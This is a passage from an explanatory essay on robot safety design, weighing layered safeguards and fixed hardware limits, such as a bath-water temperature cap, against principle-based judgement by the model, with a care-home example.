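These weaknesses are a good reason to keep a few fixed limits beneath the principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The company's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting the model that moves the robot to a reasoning model for common-sense safety and to hardware-specific controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. The layers help less if they share a weakness, such as a camera that can't detect a glass door.

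*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) offers a way to decide which dangers suit a fixed limit, placing them on a spectrum according to how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. Mathematical methods work well for collisions, where geometry is highly informative and the harm is immediate, but they often fall short on common-sense constraints.

A single request can involve both kinds of danger. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home resident in 2036 who asks a humanoid robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Engineers can cap the water temperature at, say, 43°C, with a thermostat that enforces the cap however the model interprets "toasty". But to judge whether this resident is too drowsy to be left alone in the bath, the robot needs a principle, a model that can apply it, and enough knowledge of the resident.

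Like most hand-written rules, a fixed limit applies even when it shouldn't. A robot that stops whenever the force on its joints is too high might stop while helping someone out of the bath, leaving them half standing. Designers should therefore fix a limit only where exceptions are rare and a wrong judgement by the model would do serious harm. The cap on water temperature meets both conditions, since hardly anyone needs a hotter bath and a scald can be fatal. A ban on touching people would not meet them in a care home, although AutoRT's robots could work under one in an office.
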